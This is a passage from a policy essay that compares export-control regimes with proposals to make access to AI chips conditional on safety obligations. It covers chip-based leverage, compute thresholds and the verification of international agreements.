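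Their regime would operate alongside the four existing ones and adopt controls that those could not. Members would need legal power to restrict sales to particular countries, and more licensing staff with technical expertise. In return, they would trade more freely with one another, and most American rules on foreign-made goods would not apply to their exports. Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, also considers Wassenaar weaker than CoCom, because Russia is a member, decisions require unanimity and its founding aims were limited.

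Wolf and Weinstein's proposal has two purposes that can conflict. It aims to pass ordinary non-proliferation controls that Russia vetoes, and to counter what they call China's pursuit of economic dominance in key technologies. Wassenaar could not counter China in this way even if Russia left, because its founding text rules out targeting any state. A non-proliferation regime could admit China one day, but China could hardly join a denial arrangement set up to restrain it.

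CSIS gives several reasons why governments have not created such a regime. Many countries have built their laws around Wassenaar's lists, and Taiwan, Singapore and Israel use similar controls without being members. European governments worry that a new body would openly target China and damage their trade. Trying to force Russia out could lead other members to leave. These are good reasons to keep Wassenaar, but they don't rule out a smaller group alongside it, and the matching controls already serve part of that group's purpose.

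### Early or late inclusion

In principle, a coalition that admits a rival early gives its rules wider reach but lets the rival veto how they develop. If it waits, it can write stronger rules, but the rival may feel less bound by them because it had no part in writing them.

| Case | Part in writing the rules | Veto | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, nuclear group | Full, from 1975 | Yes | Rules tightened in 1992 with Russia inside |
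| Russia, Wassenaar | Some, late in the talks | Yes | Promise on Iran lapsed; new controls blocked since 2022 |
| China, nuclear group | None before 2004 | Yes | Sold Pakistan more reactors than it had declared |
| China, missile regime | None | No | Adopted a similar list, but members still distrusted its exports |
| India, three regimes | None before entry | Yes | Aligned its controls and chaired Wassenaar in 2023 |

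The cases support only part of this. Wider reach was a benefit, since a nuclear rule without the Soviet Union would have left out one of the largest suppliers. But early entry did not stop the nuclear suppliers from tightening their rules in 1992, when Russia shared their aim. Russia's veto became a serious problem for the Wassenaar Arrangement only after relations collapsed, 26 years after the arrangement was founded. China joined the nuclear group late but received the same veto as the founders, so delaying a rival's entry only postpones its veto.

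Admitting a rival late does have one advantage. Under the consensus rule, a newcomer can block new controls but can't repeal existing ones by itself. That protection is more useful for reactors, whose basic dangers change slowly, than for frontier AI models. An AI test that was demanding when a rival joined could be useless two years later, and the rival could veto its replacement.

Helping to write a rule also doesn't seem to determine whether a country follows it. Russia helped write the nuclear guidelines and China did not, yet both found exceptions for a favoured customer. Candidates made their largest concessions before admission, when they still had something to gain. Russia made its promise on Iran while it was waiting for a seat, and China and India tightened their export controls as non-members. Once a country was admitted, the other members had little left to offer it and could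 not expel it.

An AI coalition could therefore admit a rival early to the parts where a veto does little harm, such as incident warnings and published test methods, and let it vote on stricter rules only while it continues to comply. The coalition could also update technical standards without unanimity. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, if consensus fails, the parties can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote, and the new limits bind everyone. The United States, Russia and China all accept this for refrigerants. They would find it much harder to accept for AI, where being outvoted could mean changing how their leading laboratories work.

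## Proposals that tie access to AI chips to safety obligations

The offer of membership in the older regimes stopped being an incentive once a country had joined, but access to AI chips could remain one for longer. Belfield points out that the best chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make them outdated within years or even months. A laboratory that wants to compete at the frontier has to keep buying them, so a coalition that sold only to countries with safety rules could check those rules before every large order.

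Several authors have proposed versions of this exchange since 2023. Their proposals follow the logic of nuclear sales, in which a buyer accepts inspections to get a reactor. Most go further than the Diffusion Framework's security conditions, because they would regulate how companies develop frontier models as well as how they guard their data centres.

### Five designs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a new International AI Organization certify countries instead of companies. The idea comes from civil aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each government oversees its airlines and publishes the results. The agency doesn't punish anyone itself, but American regulators can ban a country's airlines from the United States if the country's oversight falls short of the agency's standards.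 China and the European Union have related policies, so governments have to meet at least some of the standards if they want their airlines to reach the largest markets.

To earn an AI certificate, a government would have to license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, frontier models above a certain size, and the companies that train those models. Trager and colleagues suggest setting the model threshold at 10^24 computational operations in training. Data-centre operators would account for every chip they bought, refuse to serve unlicensed developers and report customers who trained frontier models. The organisation would check the country's laws and its ability to enforce them. National regulators would deal with the companies, which would keep trade secrets away from foreign inspectors, but a small country could ask the organisation to monitor its companies instead.

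Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Governments usually find it hard to gather support for punishing a country that breaks an agreement, but this rule would make punishment the default, so they would need support to waive it. The arrangement would still be fragile, because other countries could stop enforcing the restrictions if one or two of the biggest markets left.

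*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition whose members make three commitments. They would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes and share the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise gain little. They would also keep chips, cloud computing and dangerous model weights from outsiders who could undermine the first two commitments. O'Keefe expects the group to look like a modern CoCom at first. An international body would write the standards, and each member would put them into national law. The body's experts would inspect members, members would review one another, and the most influential governments would add their own intelligence. A government that broke the rules could be expelled and so lose access to frontier chips and software.

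Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would apply the NPT's rule on nuclear exports to chips. An International AI Agency would help set safety and security standards for frontier AI and monitor how well countries met them. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. A country that failed could qualify later by correcting the problem.

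Belfield would introduce the system in four stages:

- Chip companies and cloud providers record who owns each advanced chip. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough for a basic register.
- Auditors check a random sample of suppliers and data centres. If a chip has disappeared, its last recorded holder is responsible.
- Manufacturers build security features into new chips. One such feature answers a coded signal, and the time it takes shows roughly where the chip is. A chip that someone had moved from Europe to China would answer slightly too late.
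- Members withhold the chips from countries outside the agreement.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more openly competitive plan in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of the technology to a growing group of countries in exchange for supporting its strategy. Eventually its adversaries would be so isolated that they would do better to stop competing and accept the same offer. Amodei proposed no inspectors and no safety standard for members. The essay may not reflect Amodei's full position today, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* mentions that Amodei has called for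 coordination on the pace of frontier AI development.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the two main rivals in AI, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to make AI safe before it far surpasses people, which could lead to human extinction. The coalition would stop progress towards such systems until the dangers are under control, which could take decades.

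Nobody in the coalition could train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The coalition would also ban research that advanced AI towards superintelligence or made cheating easier. Countries that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused could face export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects.

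### Shared limits, China's place and the credibility of the offer

| Design | Would the coalition accept the same limits? | Would China be in from the start? | What would make the offer of access credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Yes, for civilian AI | Possibly, though a smaller group might begin | Outside audits against a common standard |
| O'Keefe | Yes | Left open | Promised benefits and checks on the strongest members |
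| Belfield | Yes, through national regulation | Probably not | An agency's finding that the buyer complies |
| Amodei | No safety limits proposed | No | The coalition's wish for wider support |
| Scher and colleagues | Yes, including a ban on the largest training runs | Yes, as joint leader | Each side can check the other and can leave |

All of these designs except Amodei's would bind the members' own conduct, which CoCom never did. But the limits have gaps for AI that serves national security, which would worry a rival most. Trager and colleagues leave out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, which they think needs separate talks. O'Keefe admits that governments may be lenient with their own AI projects, or with national companies that serve their security goals. China could therefore confirm that American chatbots were well regulated without learning anything about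 the models the Pentagon was training.

Belfield expects China to stay outside at first because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the chip controls, and Western fear of espionage. O'Keefe thinks China's membership may become necessary, because Chips for Peace would be much weaker if China made its own advanced chips while outside it. Scher and colleagues consider a pause without China almost useless. They estimated in November 2025 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, they thought the next country would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

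The offer of access is the least developed part of most of these plans. In a footnote, Trager and colleagues say that certification would probably be necessary but "not a sufficient" condition for buying chips, because current export restrictions also depend on other factors. A government could therefore license its laboratories, pass the audit and still be denied chips, a risk that matters more to China than the rest of the plan.

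Belfield's paper has a similar problem. Belfield defends the Secure Chips Agreement as gentler than today's controls because it gives China a way to get the restrictions loosened. Belfield also proposes a joint American and allied project to train frontier models. Manufacturers might eventually sell the newest chips only to this project. Belfield says the project and the agreement would both continue to keep China from competing at the cutting edge. If the project had bought all the best chips, a Chinese laboratory would gain little from a certificate that allowed it to buy them.

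### When an outsider would join

The credibility of the offer matters so much because the value of access to an outsider has to be weighted by the chance of receiving it. Let b be the value of access, p the chance that the coalition grants it and keeps granting it, c the burden of the obligations, and s the value of going alone. The outsider joins if p × b − c is greater than s.

Suppose b is 10, c is 3 and s is 2, in any unit the outsider cares about. Joining is then worthwhile only if 10p is more than 5, so p must exceed 0.5. If going alone becomes more attractive and s rises to 5, p must exceed 0.8. An outsider that puts its chance of lasting access at 70 percent would accept the offer in the first case and reject it in the second, even though the coalition's terms are the same.

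Denying chips for a long time can lower p, because an outsider can judge the coalition's intentions only by its conduct. The United States has tightened and loosened its chip controls on China several times since 2022, and none of these decisions depended on how carefully Chinese laboratories handled their models. Belfield notes that the controls have strong support from both American parties. This support makes the threat of continued denial more believable but a promise to lift the controls less believable.

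Denying chips also changes s, though not always in the same direction. At first it makes going alone harder for the outsider, because its laboratories run short of chips. Over time it gives the outsider's government a reason to pay for chip factories, and its engineers a reason to get more from the hardware they have. China's small orders for the H200 suggest this is already happening. The coalition's bargaining position is therefore probably strongest early on, before the outsider has paid for an alternative. If the coalition denies chips for years before offering them in return for safety rules, it may have to offer a far more reliable deal, because the outsider will trust it less.

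The calculation assumes that the outsider meets all its obligations first and can't return to its old position if the coalition breaks its word. One remedy would be to let the outsider drop its obligations as soon as access stopped, without losing anything by having joined. It would then get b − c with probability p and s otherwise, so joining would be worthwhile at any positive p as long as b − c was greater than s. With b at 10, c at 3 and s at 5, the outsider would join, because b − c would be 7.

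No real agreement can be reversed quickly and completely. A country could not reopen a closed chip factory in a week or erase what inspectors had learned. But the two sides could make an agreement easier to reverse by exchanging small steps, such as one shipment of chips for the registration of one group of data centres. O'Keefe raises the opposite danger, that a country might leave the agreement but keep the chips and model weights it had received.

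Belfield describes a device that would reduce this danger. A chip would need a regularly renewed digital certificate to run at full speed, so the seller could stop renewing it if the buyer cheated. But the buyer would have to trust the seller never to withhold renewal over an unrelated dispute, and Pakistani officers refused to trust American warhead locks in that way. The device would protect the seller and lower p for the buyer, unless a neutral agency held the key.

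### How much leverage chips give

A coalition's leverage depends on how much better off an outsider would be with its chips than without them. By late 2026, four years after the first chip controls, the best models with published weights were Chinese and still trailed the leading American models by some months. The controls may have kept China from catching up, but they did not leave it far behind. Published weights also strengthen the bargaining position of other countries considering an offer, because they can download a capable Chinese model without accepting anyone's safety rules, though they would still need chips to run it for many users.

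A lag of a few months leaves a country further behind when progress is fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of model capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years before publication as in the two years before that, with the speedup starting in April 2024. At the faster pace, a six-month lag produces nearly twice the capability gap it did before. Access to the frontier may therefore still be very valuable. But the speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, so new training methods probably contributed to it along with more chips.

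The strongest recent evidence against the idea that control over chips gives leverage comes from Anthropic, which published training figures on 4 December 2026 that AI companies normally keep secret. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Belfield, whose case for chip controls depends on computing power continuing to drive progress, had expected the generation of frontier models after GPT-4 to need between 10^26 and 10^27 operations by about 2025.

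*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms. Sam McCandlish, also a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could therefore miss capable models and that Anthropic had been recommending 10^25 since June, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). A lower threshold might bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation than most competitors', so the company was not simply arguing for lighter rules, though it did have a commercial reason to advertise its efficiency.

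The number of chips these figures imply can be estimated roughly from the speed of an H100, which peaks at about 10^15 operations a second and might reach 40 percent of that in training.

| Size of training run (operations) | H100s needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|
| 10^26 | about 29,000 |
| 4 × 10^24, the estimate for DeepSeek-R1 in Scher and colleagues | about 1,200 |
| 10^24 | about 290 |

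A smuggler might hide 290 chips but would struggle to hide 29,000. The American rule of November 2026 sets a limit of roughly 760 H100s. A Chinese company renting just under that many could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in about 38 days and one the size of R1's in about five months.

These numbers understate what a laboratory needs, because they cover only the final training run. Developers also need chips to run the many experiments that help them find methods that work, and to serve their customers. That is why Kaplan can credit algorithms with most of the progress and still call computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some algorithms also work better at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient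 at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. A country short of chips would gain much less from learning such a method than one with plenty.

Anthropic's figures also don't cover the whole industry, and other leading companies have not released comparable ones. The pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for agreements that verify computing power. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement concerned most Claude models, so the strongest, such as Fable and Mythos, may well have used more.

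Chips therefore still give a coalition leverage, but more over the ability to do research and serve millions of users than over the ability to train one dangerous model. In the calculation, better algorithms can both lower b and raise s. If b fell from 10 to 8 and s was 5, p × 8 − 3 would be at most 5 even if access were certain, so the outsider would have no reason to join.

### Objections

Belfield expects critics to say of a chip agreement what they say of the NPT, that it unfairly divides states allowed to hold a dangerous capability from the rest. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy many advanced chips and could resent losing access until they had regulators that satisfied the agency. O'Keefe would address this by offering countries subsidised access to models, computing capacity, technical help or cash in return for accepting the rules, and by letting them help design the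 package from the beginning. Trager and colleagues would give more influence to whichever states had the most advanced AI industries at the time, so a country that caught up would gain a larger say.

These are real concessions, but the benefits that are safest for the coalition to share are also the easiest to withdraw. A country that leaves the agreement can keep any chips it has received, but if it has only access to a model on an American server, it can lose that overnight, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026. Recipients would therefore want chips, while the coalition would prefer to offer access. O'Keefe concedes that nobody has yet designed a benefit that gives recipients real independence and lasts after they leave.

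Another worry is that conditional access would speed up the race it is meant to slow, by giving an excluded country more reason to smuggle chips, make its own and find algorithms that need fewer of them. Belfield replies that today's controls already create these incentives, that little smuggling was taking place, and that China was years away from having its own supply of advanced chips. The comparison with today's controls is sound, because offering an excluded country a way out of an existing embargo should not make it try harder to evade that embargo. But the reply was stronger in 2024, before billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips had reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

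It does not help Amodei's plan, in which the coalition itself has to move quickly to stay ahead and would have little time for safety work if its lead were only a few months. Scher and colleagues would give up the American lead instead. They accept that this would also sacrifice some benefits of better AI, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and they acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

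Verification is weak in all the designs, though in different places. O'Keefe says that nobody knows how well the proposed hardware checks would withstand a determined government. Belfield describes one check in which an auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with a secret training run can't answer in time, and the auditor learns nothing about the chip's work. This only catches chips the auditor knows about. Finding the others would take purchase records, electricity bills, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspection rules could also take years to negotiate. The IAEA took thirteen years after its founding to agree on its inspection model.

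Low limits on chips would slow hidden training runs. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to complete 10^24 operations, so the rule Scher and colleagues propose would seriously hinder anyone trying to exceed their ban in secret. But the same chips could finish a run of 10^22 operations in about 18 days, and each improvement in algorithms increases what a run of that size can achieve. This is why their agreement also restricts research, which is much harder to inspect than a building full of chips because someone can write down a new training method without using noticeable electricity.

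Fixed limits will also need regular revision. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests that experts lower a threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computing power than before. An agreement could also add a measure that doesn't depend on chips. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Laboratories would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This limit would apply however little computing power a model's training used, but Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at coding and science. A foreign inspector would also have to trust the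 laboratory's measurement or get enough access to the model to repeat it.

Finally, a rival may say that the safety rules are a pretext for keeping it weak. This charge is strongest against Amodei's plan, which openly aims at military superiority. It is weakest against the plan from Scher and colleagues, which would require American laboratories to stop their largest training runs on the same day as Chinese ones. Belfield, O'Keefe, and Trager and colleagues can answer that the members of their proposed coalitions would regulate themselves too. But the US government could still refuse to sell chips to a Chinese laboratory that met the same standards as American ones.

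A coalition could answer the charge better by agreeing in advance that its members must license a sale if the inspecting agency makes a positive finding. It could also publish a short list of military exceptions, so that a buyer knew before paying for anything which chips it could not get however well it behaved. This would raise p for civilian chips, but only if governments gave up much of their freedom to refuse licenses. American officials who value the controls mainly as a way to hold China back would have little reason to agree, and Beijing would see from their refusal that holding China back came before safety.
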